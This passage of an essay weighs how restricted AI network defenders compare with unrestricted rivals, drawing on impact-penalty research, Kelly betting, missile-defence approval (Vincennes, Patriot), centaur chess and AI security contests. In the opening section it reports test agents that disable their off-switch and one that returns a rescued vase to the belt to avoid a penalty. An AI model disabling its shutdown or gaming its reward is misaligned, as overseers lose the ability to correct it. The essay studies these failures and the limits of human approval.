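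Another option is to compare the world with how it was when the agent started. A takeover would then count as a change, which would give the defender a reason to prevent it. But the agent also resists harmless changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) finds that agents with this baseline interfere with other agents to prevent irreversible changes. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet moving towards a person, although the designers wanted it to leave the pallet alone. It also disabled the off-switch. A network defender built this way might resist a software update as well as an attack.

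The original inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, does not solve the problem and adds another. In a standard test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. By the same logic, a defender might expel an intruder, collect its reward and let the intruder back in.

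The agent could also look less far ahead. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and it can still disable the off-switch one step later. Under the discount rate Turner and colleagues used, disabling it now is worth 250 and waiting a step is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. A short-sighted defender could likewise stop an intruder with little penalty, as long as it acted before the last moment. But the version of AUP that made this one-step comparison also disabled the off-switch. To prevent that, the designers had the agent compare the results of acting and not acting several steps later.

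Experts can write a baseline that is safer than doing nothing, such as steering the car within its lane or keeping a firewall running. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one takes time, is not always possible and remains an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. Against an attacker, a scripted baseline helps only if the script would hold off the attack. Otherwise, a successful defence still has to depart far from the baseline.

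Lowering λ reduces the penalty on every action, including harmful ones. In the example above, the defender acts only if λ is below 0.25. At λ = 0.25, the penalty for an action that halves all the agent's auxiliary values is 0.125, down from about 0.34. An attack that would leave only a hundredth of the original value requires λ to be about 0.01. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warn that a designer who gradually relaxes the penalty may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is dangerous, without finding a useful setting between them.

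*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts a similar penalty automatically, increasing caution after a harmful outcome and relaxing it after a safe one. Its guarantee assumes that enough caution eventually keeps losses low, which is false if an attacker profits from inaction.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a case closer to defence, in which an AI could aim a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the planet is a large impact. They propose using two AIs, each assuming that the other is switched off. One calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each expects the laser to miss, so each expects its own answer to have little impact, but the two answers together aim the laser correctly and it hits the asteroid.

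The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe that both are active. An asteroid doesn't react, so the AIs need only calculate two numbers. But an AI defending a network has to watch what is happening and respond, so it would soon notice that the other AI is active.

They also suggest exempting a particular result from the penalty. For example, an AI that gives stock tips could have a low impact compared with a world in which a random tip happened to succeed. This is safest when success without the AI is reasonably likely, such as the 1 in 1,000 odds in one of their examples. It is less suitable for a defence that would succeed by luck only once in a million attempts. Exempting the AI's advice itself avoids this difficulty, but then nothing limits the danger in the advice.

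Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a high penalty should ask its designer for guidance. This could help distinguish a rescue from an accident, since a person can tell an intruder from an owner. But the impact limit then becomes a requirement for approval, and the defender has to wait while the attack continues.

### When caution wins

In repeated gambles, caution can make an agent richer as well as safer. Suppose an agent can bet any fraction f of its wealth, again and again, on an even-money gamble that it wins 60% of the time. A win adds the stake to its wealth and a loss removes it. The average growth per round, measured in the logarithm of wealth, is

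g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The average growth per round in the logarithm of wealth is highest at f = 0.2, the Kelly fraction, named after J. L. Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. At that stake the logarithm grows by about 0.020 a round, which corresponds to wealth growing by about 2%. At f = 0.5 it falls by about 0.034 a round on average, even though every bet is in the agent's favour. For example, a win followed by a loss at f = 0.5 turns $100 into $150 and then $75.

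The table compares three stakes. Typical wealth is an agent's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, if it wins exactly 60% of its bets.

| Stake per round | Growth in average wealth per round | Typical wealth after 10 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Average wealth grows fastest when agents bet everything, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. An optimiser that maximises only expected wealth will therefore stake everything every time and almost certainly go broke. A defender facing one such opponent can stake 20% of its wealth each time and wait for the opponent to go broke.

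Some forms of risk aversion don't give this result. The risk-averse agent that Dhoot and colleagues aimed to train would stake about $20 on this gamble whether it had $100 or $1 million. With $100, that is almost exactly the Kelly fraction, but with $1 million, the stake is 0.002% of the agent's wealth and earns about $4 a round on average. This is reassuring in an AI that people don't want to accumulate power, but a defender with the same preferences would fall behind any rival whose bets grew with its wealth.

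### One lucky rival among a thousand

The outcome changes when there are many reckless opponents. Suppose 1,000 of them each stake everything on a separate gamble in each of ten rounds. The chance of winning all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so about six survive. Each survivor has 1,024 times its starting wealth, while the typical cautious player has 1.2 times. This arithmetic underlies Christiano's concern that a lucky reckless agent can pull ahead.

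| Rounds | Expected survivors out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one survives | Each survivor's wealth | Typical cautious player's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | Almost 100% | 32 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 38% | 32,768 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.6% | 1,048,576 | 1.5 |

The cautious player would typically need about 344 rounds to reach 1,024 times its starting wealth. It will outlast the reckless players if the game continues long enough, since they will probably all be out after 20 rounds. But a reckless player that survives can stop gambling once it is far enough ahead, or use its wealth to end the contest.

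A defender that starts with most of the resources is much safer. Suppose again that the defender has 99 units and its opponents have 1, now divided equally among 1,000 reckless agents. An agent that wins ten rounds in a row still has only about 1 unit. To overtake a defender that stakes 20% each round, it needs 18 straight wins from the start, and the chance that any of the thousand manages this is about 10%.

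If a decisive strike takes only 10 units, however, 14 wins are enough. The chance that at least one agent reaches 14 wins is about 54%, although the defender would typically still have around eight times that agent's resources.

The chance that at least one reckless agent wins ten times in a row also depends on the number of independent attempts. It is 99.8% with 1,000 agents, about 45% with 100, and about 6% with ten. If all 1,000 are copies of one AI and bet on the same events, they win or lose together, so the chance that any survive is the 0.6% chance that they all do.

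These figures are based on the assumption that a losing gamble harms only the gambler. A failed attempt to seize a power grid or release a pathogen could hurt the defender as well, so waiting for reckless rivals to ruin themselves may be dangerous. In the model, everyone also has an endless supply of favourable bets, which real competitors don't have.

A cautious defender can also lose because it has too little time. Suppose it must double its resources within three rounds to survive an attack. If it stakes the Kelly fraction of 20% each round, defeat is certain, since even three wins would give it only 1.73 times its starting resources. If it bets everything once and then stops, it has a 60% chance of success. Staking the Kelly fraction does protect a defender that is ahead and has time to wait.

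## Human approval in missile defence and at machine speed

Ship and air defence crews may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at incoming missiles, and militaries have worked under that pressure for decades. Their record shows what a defender loses by requiring human approval when time is short, and how much that approval protects against mistakes.

Three American systems account for much of that record. Warships carry Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, as a last defence against missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and missile launchers. Patriot launches missiles from the ground against aircraft and ballistic missiles. All three can fire automatically, but their crews do not always enable this.

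### What the human decides in each mode

In manual mode, the equipment shows the crew what its sensors have detected. A person identifies each object, chooses which to attack and gives the order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out which objects look threatening and proposes how to engage them, but a person must authorise each shot.

In an automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that fits its settings. People make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the settings and switch the mode on. The operator then watches and can stop the system. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this earlier authorisation is where human judgement matters, and that the phrase "human in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack.

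Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. A psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American tactical weapons able to use lethal force with minimal direct human oversight.

### The time budget

Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 25 km away, all approaching at the same speed. At 300 metres per second they arrive in about 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 28. If one operator takes 5 seconds to approve each shot, they can approve 16 shots in the slower case but only five in the faster one, so three of the fast missiles reach the ship before anyone has approved a shot at them.

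For k operators, a detection distance D, a missile speed v and an approval time a, the number of approvals is

k × D / (v × a),

with D / (v × a) rounded down to a whole number, because half an approval is no use.

This calculation favours the defender because it ignores the time its own missiles need to fly. If they travel at 900 metres per second and must hit each fast missile at least 2 km from the ship, the last useful approval comes after about 23 seconds, so the operator has time to approve only four of the eight shots. If the ship detected the fast missiles earlier, at 36 km, one operator could approve all eight shots, though this again ignores the interceptors' flight time.

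A gun like Phalanx has much less time because it works at close range. If it opens fire at 1.5 km, a 5-second approval takes up all of a slow missile's remaining flight time, and a fast missile hits the ship in less than 2 seconds. Nobody can approve individual shots at that range, so the crew has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire.

The table compares several arrangements for the eight missiles, again ignoring the interceptors' flight time.

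| Arrangement | Missiles engaged at 300 m/s | Missiles engaged at 900 m/s | Targets a person examines at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Two operators share the approvals | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One operator approves the whole group in 10 seconds | 8 | 8 | None individually |
| The system fires unless one operator vetoes the shot | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| A commander approves this class of target before the attack | 8 | 8 | None individually |

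Adding a second operator keeps a person examining every target, but the two operators have to avoid working on the same missile. If that coordination adds 2 seconds to each approval, they clear only six between them. The attacker can also send more missiles. Forty fast ones would require eight operators even with perfect coordination, while approving a whole class takes no longer for forty missiles than for eight.

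With a veto, the system holds each shot for as long as it safely can while the operator checks the targets. One operator still has time to check only five of the eight. Under individual approval, nobody fires at the other three, so any missiles among them get through. Under a veto, the system fires at all three, even if one is a friendly aircraft. If the operator checks targets in random order, a friendly aircraft among the eight has a 3 in 8 chance of going unchecked. A veto therefore shifts the risk from slow human checks from the people on the ship to anyone the system has mistaken for a threat.

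### When people identified the target

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* records that all 290 people on board died. People had identified the target and decided to fire.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. The plane had taken off from an airfield the Iranian military also used, was heading for the ship and did not answer radio warnings.

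The crew had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after their equipment picked up a military identification signal, which the airliner was not sending. The signal may have come from another aircraft. An operator had aimed the equipment at the area around the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner away from there.

Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, when it was in fact climbing. The investigation found that Aegis had collected accurate data, so the error arose between the machine and the captain. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

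Officials disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Crowe thought the false altitude reports were unlikely to have decided the outcome, since the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a possible attacker anyway. Crowe was judging a fellow naval officer, and he placed the main responsibility on Iran. Even on his account, human approval did little to protect the airliner, because the captain had neither the time nor the information to tell it from a threat.

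More automation might have helped without giving Aegis permission to fire. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display would have shown the captain the correct answer without slowing the decision. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, although much of that advantage disappears close to an airfield.

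### When people trusted the machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reliance on automation led Patriot batteries to shoot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

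The equipment that should have recognised friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars that might have exposed a mistake. The Register's (2004) account of the British findings on the Tornado describes a failed identification system and inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. A person who sees only the computer's conclusion has little basis for overruling it, so requiring someone to press a button would not have been enough.

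Patriot succeeded at its main task, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among the coalition. But Patriot also engaged the two friendly aircraft, bringing the total to 11 engagements. Two of 11 is 18%, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure for engagements against friendly forces.

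Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. A system that wrongly attacked only one flight in 20,000 would therefore be expected to attack two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged that the automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch.

The trade-off between the two kinds of error depends on how many people each would kill. Let L be the deaths that firing would prevent if the target is a missile, and C the deaths it would cause if the target is harmless. With no time to learn more, firing saves lives on average when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds

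C / (C + L).

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that failing to fire at an Iraqi missile could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If failing to fire at a missile would kill 1,000 people (L) and hitting a friendly aircraft would kill 10 (C), firing makes sense once the probability that the target is a missile reaches about 1%. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold rises to about 22%.

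In 2003, however, crews often had time to learn more. The same slides give a flight time of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile. Radar would not cover all of that flight, but a few seconds of checking would still have been a modest delay, and there were only nine missiles in a month. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that an army briefing after the losses advised crews to operate Patriot manually instead of automatically.

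The Defense Science Board likewise recommended more operator control. It also expected future wars to require defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would give operators more to check and less time for each decision. No single operating mode suits both a mass attack and a period when there are few threats and many friendly aircraft, so someone has to notice when conditions change.

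### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, including those that select and engage targets under an operator's supervision to defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them. These systems must be for local defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or involve too many targets at once, and they may target only "materiel" (equipment, not people). The exemption also covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

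These systems still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and clear controls for switching functions off. If a system cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. These limits on place and target make it possible to give permission in advance, but they would not have prevented the losses of 1988 or 2003, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside.

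The U.S. Department of Defense's earlier *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed supervised autonomous defence only for crewed bases and vehicles, and it permitted a waiver of the senior review for urgent military need. The 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and "networked" defence, in which the weapon does not have to be at the base it protects.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 rules may already have changed. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

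In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the hurry and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. In a July article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions and keeping its basic structure.

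Other American documents also point towards humans supervising AI instead of approving each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a possible future in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. Humans start the actions today, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions.

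Officials have also begun to treat delay itself as a danger. In a September 2026 memo on drone defences, they told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is meant to get equipment to troops faster and does not change the rules for using it.

### The same budget inside a network

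Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its rules on supervised defence do not apply to computer networks, but the time limits on human approval are a problem there too. By CrowdStrike's figures, an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to move to other machines, and took 27 seconds in the fastest case.

Suppose a defensive AI asks an analyst for permission to disconnect eight machines, and each decision takes 5 minutes. In 29 minutes the analyst can approve five of the eight, the same result as for the fast missiles. In 27 seconds the analyst can't approve any, and approving all eight would require a decision every 3.4 seconds, which is too fast to investigate anything.

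These figures assume that an analyst is on duty. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without allowing for holidays or illness. An organisation with a single daytime analyst has nobody on duty for about three-quarters of the week. Attackers can choose those hours, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took place largely over a weekend.

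A late approval is more useful against a network intrusion than against a missile, because a missile does its damage when it arrives, while an intruder who has reached a second machine may still be far from the data or systems that matter. But the intrusion can keep spreading while the defender waits. If the number of compromised machines doubled every 29 minutes, one machine would become about four in an hour and about 18 in two hours. After an eight-hour night with nobody on duty, the intruder could have reached every machine in most companies. Real intruders are usually more selective, but a defender that has to wait until morning may have much more to repair.

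### Authorising reversible actions in advance

Unlike missile crews, network defenders can often stop an attack with an action that they can undo. A defensive AI can disconnect a laptop, suspend a user's session or block an address before a human checks the decision, because an analyst can reverse any of these actions later.

The formula for firing at a possible missile also shows why this matters. Let L now be the loss that acting immediately would prevent if the attack is real, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Suppose L is $20,000. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake might cost $200 in lost work, so acting at once is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. Wiping a machine that has no backup might cost $50,000, which raises the threshold to about 71%. If the system estimates a 10% probability of attack, it should therefore disconnect the laptop immediately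 but get human approval before wiping a machine that has no backup.

This supports the "action envelope" proposed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The difficult part is deciding which actions count as reversible. An analyst can reconnect a hospital's medication system in seconds, but cannot undo the harm to a patient who missed a dose while it was offline. The test has to include any harm done before someone reverses the action, so the same command may be safe on an office laptop but dangerous on a hospital server.

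An AI might have permission to disconnect a machine for 30 minutes, after which the machine reconnects unless an analyst extends the order. This time limit reduces the damage from a false alarm that nobody notices, but it also gives a patient intruder another chance when the order expires. The organisation could let the AI renew the order when a long disconnection would do little harm, and require human approval otherwise.

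Permission also has to account for the combined effect of many small actions. If an attacker can set off false alarms on fifty servers, an AI with permission to disconnect any one of them may shut down the whole business. A cap on simultaneous disconnections prevents this, but if a real attack hits more servers than the cap allows, the AI has to wait for a person to approve disconnecting the rest.

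Deleting data, wiping machines and damaging computers outside the organisation's network are poor candidates for advance permission, because reviewing a mistake later can't undo it. These actions also tend to be less urgent. Disconnecting an infected machine usually stops the intruder from using it, so wiping it can wait until an analyst has examined it.

Missile defence has no such substitute, because a crew cannot disconnect a missile and examine it later. Militaries therefore authorise an irreversible action in advance and accept that it will sometimes kill the wrong people. A network defender faces the same choice only when every fast response does lasting harm, for example when disconnecting an industrial controller would damage the plant it runs. Engineers can make such cases rarer by designing plants in advance to run safely without a network connection.

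## Human and engine teams in chess

Humans and computers have played chess as teams since the 1990s, usually with far more time to think than a missile crew has. Their results help show whether a person can improve the play of a machine that is already stronger. If a person can, human approval might improve a defensive AI's decisions as well as delay them.

Players call a chess program an engine, and they call a team of a human and an engine a centaur. The human makes the final decision on each move.

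### Kasparov's experiment and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced the idea as Advanced Chess in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game and a computer to consult. Kasparov lost the first game but led 2½–1½ after four (The Independent, 1998). The match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won the play-off. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, called the exercise futile and thought the only decent game was the five-minute play-off, when neither man had time to use his computer. Both players had engines, so the match couldn't test whether a human with an engine was better than an engine alone.

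Freestyle tournaments allowed that comparison, because entrants could use any help they liked or let an engine play alone. ChessBase, a German chess software company, hosted eight of them on its server between 2005 and 2008.

The best-known story about centaurs comes from the 2005 tournament. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were American amateurs rated 1685 and about 1400, roughly the level of ordinary club players. Using three home computers, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2½–1½ in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with up to 32 processors, had failed to reach the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported.

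The winners took the final with one win and three draws, and they were experts in their own way, so the story doesn't prove that amateurs with a good method can beat anyone, as people sometimes claim. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe extensive opening preparation and detailed knowledge of each engine's weaknesses. Stephen had tried out the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine matches. Their later record was good but not exceptional. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) ranks them 33rd of 118 after 65 games.

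Engines soon did better on their own. *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, by the correspondence chess grandmaster Arno Nickel, describes the 2006 tournament. A team running Hydra won, and the engine Rybka came third without human help. Four of the eight finalists were unassisted engines. The organisers had cut each player's time from 60 minutes to 45, and they restored the longer time limit for the next tournament to give humans a larger part.

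In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing alone, topped the preliminary stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The machine finished sixth of ten in the final, which a centaur won. One opponent lured it into a prepared opening and then found an attack that depended on a sacrifice too many moves ahead for the engine to calculate in time. But Nickel also notes that one of the three entrants who tied for second had let his engine play seven of his nine games unaided.

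Even in these years, the centaurs' advantage depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle players and 849 by engines from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's moves. Engines made slightly smaller errors on average, largely because one series of matches gave them more time.

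### A shrinking lead

By 2014 the centaurs' lead over engines was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of that tournament's 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56% if a draw counts as half a win. Luck could plausibly explain a lead of this size over so few games, since a range of two standard errors around the score runs from just under 50% to 62%.

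The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so an equal split of colours would have given them about 54%. A private engine on powerful hardware had matched its centaur opponents, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses.

Accounts differ on whether an engine or a centaur won the Ultimate Challenge, a large freestyle tournament in 2017. A player called Ozymandias wrote in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the event, that the leading centaurs were better than the best engines, but only by a negligible margin.

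### What the human added

Opening preparation was probably the largest human contribution. The centaurs won 24 games against engines in 2014, 20 of them with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage almost disappeared if they gained no edge in the opening.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) gives an example from his own games. A 2014 book on a popular opening recommended castling in a certain position, and engines of the time approved, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move instead, which led to a different endgame that he won. This kind of research is now much less valuable because opponents can also look up computer evaluations of opening moves in shared databases and search millions of past games.

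Centaurs could also compare engines that disagreed. In a 2014 game, Erdogan Günes passed over a winning queen move because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. His opponent, who was running another engine, Komodo, noticed how strong the move was. In later tests, Houdini needed 80 minutes to rank it first, while Stockfish needed about three. A player who knew which engine to trust in such a position had an advantage, but that knowledge matters less as engines make fewer mistakes.

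Long-term planning was the last human advantage over engines to shrink. Engines examine a limited number of moves ahead, so they can miss a plan whose benefit appears much later. In the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Championship, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn by one square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed the opponent to claim a draw. Edwards tried something else and drew after 119 moves. He suggests that such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope left for humans now that engines use neural networks.

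Human involvement also had disadvantages. Centaurs lost time operating their software and sometimes entered or interpreted moves incorrectly, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time to calculate.

These drawbacks can outweigh the benefits even if the human's skill stays the same. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an engine's bad moves and replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. The table shows the effect over 1,000 moves as the engine improves.

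| Engine's bad moves | Bad moves corrected | Good moves spoiled | Change in bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 32 fewer |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 1 fewer |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 more |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 19.5 more |

With these rates, the reviewer helps only if more than about 4% of the engine's moves are bad. The best way to guard against a stronger engine's mistakes may therefore be to intervene very rarely.

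### A world title with two wins

In correspondence chess, players may take days over a move, and the international federation's rules allow engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only two more. One of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other reportedly came when an opponent left the tournament. Edwards writes that strong correspondence events now regularly end without any wins.

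Draws also became more common in freestyle chess, making up 62% of games in the 2007 final and 72.5% of games between centaurs by the 18th round of the 2014 tournament. Thomas Zipproth, who compiles a computer opening book, warned in the 2017 discussion that mouse slips and lost connections would decide tournaments if engines hardly ever beat one another. The human's main effect on the result may then be to lose an occasional game by accident.

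### A simulated centaur

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested teamwork by replacing the human with Maia, a model trained to copy human players, which played at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a separate program called the manager chose between their moves.

The teams played 1,000 games against Stockfish under each manager, playing both colours from 500 starting positions. The table gives the average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

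| Player or manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Team with a manager that could simulate the opponent | 0.80 |

The trained manager raised the score from Maia's 0.40 to 0.54, although nobody had taught it chess and it didn't see the moves its players proposed. The strongest engine used as manager would have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself, but it added little when it could only choose between two weaker players' moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would have to finish it. A human approver could make a similar mistake by choosing a plan that an expert could complete but the defensive AI could not.

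The gain disappeared as the partners became less equal. When Leela was somewhat stronger than Maia, both the trained manager and the engine manager still improved on Leela alone, but with the two strongest versions of Leela, neither did. The manager that could simulate the opponent still made large gains by letting Maia choose a few important moves. Maia could therefore still help, but a manager without access to the opponent's program could not tell when to use it. A human defender doesn't know an attacker's future decisions either.

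Research outside chess gives a similar result. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI working alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the human was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, and approving a defensive action is a decision. But these experiments mostly measured task performance, and improving it isn't the only reason to require human approval.

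### When a draw is enough

Judging by the chess record, if a defensive AI becomes much better than people at choosing responses, requiring human approval could slow it down without improving its choices, or could make them worse. But people require approval partly because the AI may have the wrong goals. Chess teams don't face that risk, because Stockfish isn't going to lose on purpose, so the human is there only to help the team win.

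A reviewer who makes more mistakes than they prevent may still be worth having if the mistakes they prevent are much worse. In the table of 1,000 moves, the reviewer of an engine with 10 bad moves corrects 5 and spoils about 20 good ones. That reviewer is worthwhile if the average corrected mistake would have done more than four times as much harm as a spoiled move. If the engine makes only one bad move in 1,000, it would have to do about 40 times as much harm. Someone who can stop an AI from wiping a hospital's records might easily meet that standard.

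The high number of draws is also encouraging for a restricted defender. A defender succeeds if it keeps its losses tolerable, so the equivalent of a draw is enough, and it doesn't need to find a brilliant counterattack.

Some evidence suggests that a correspondence chess player can defend successfully without matching an opponent's equipment. Nickel noticed in 2014 that ordinary computers handled many positions without error, which left opponents with better hardware fewer mistakes to exploit. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a leading American correspondence player, said that he had used the same computer since 2008 and expected players would soon be able to choose a set of openings with which they never lost.

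Morrow was also certain that AlphaZero, a new engine that had taught itself chess, would never beat him in a correspondence game. Nobody tested this, and he may have underestimated the engine, since he doubted it would even reach the semi-finals of a leading engine tournament. By 2023 Edwards counted Leela, an open-source engine built on the same approach, among the programs that had made winning so difficult. But a stronger engine cannot force a win from a position that is a draw with correct play.

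A chess player can lose one game and still win the tournament, but a defender may not recover from one successful attack. Even a very low rate of defeat can therefore be dangerous if the contest is repeated often enough. A defender that loses 1% of independent contests has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a loss. Reducing the rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%.

### What chess leaves out

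The prospects of a draw in chess depend on both players starting with the same pieces. Most experts believe that neither player can force a win from that position. A security team may begin at a disadvantage, with an unpatched server or an intruder already inside the network. Perfect decisions after that point may not be enough, just as perfect play would not save a chess player who started without a queen.

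In chess, both players also see every piece, so an engine can calculate the consequences of any legal move. In a computer network, an intruder can hide on several machines, and disconnecting one may alert the intruder before the defender finds the others. A human who knows that a strange login came from a colleague on holiday could add information that the AI lacks. This gives people a larger role than they have in chess, although an attacker can also deceive them.

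The rules of chess are fixed, so an opponent cannot introduce a new piece or interfere with the other player's engine. Network attackers, by contrast, use flaws that defenders have never seen and may steal an analyst's password to approve their own actions. Years of opening research can bring a chess player closer to a reliable draw, but each software update can make some of a network defender's preparation obsolete.

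Correspondence players also have ample time, and their opponents must wait for them to move, so stopping for human approval does them little harm. A network intruder, however, keeps acting while an analyst decides. This delay matters least for the centaurs' opening preparation. Security teams can similarly use an AI to work out responses before an attack, when they still have time to compare different systems' advice and look for mistakes.

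## AI attackers and AI defenders in security contests

Security contests are closer than chess to what a network defender faces. Few of them require the defending AI to get approval before acting or to refuse certain requests, but they show how well AI defends when it is free to act, and how its defense suffers when it also has to keep a website running.

DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, described the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge as the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. The machines had to find, exploit and patch software flaws. They exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs in the contest, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). Newer contests use much more capable agents built on large language models.

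### Patching a machine while an opponent attacks it

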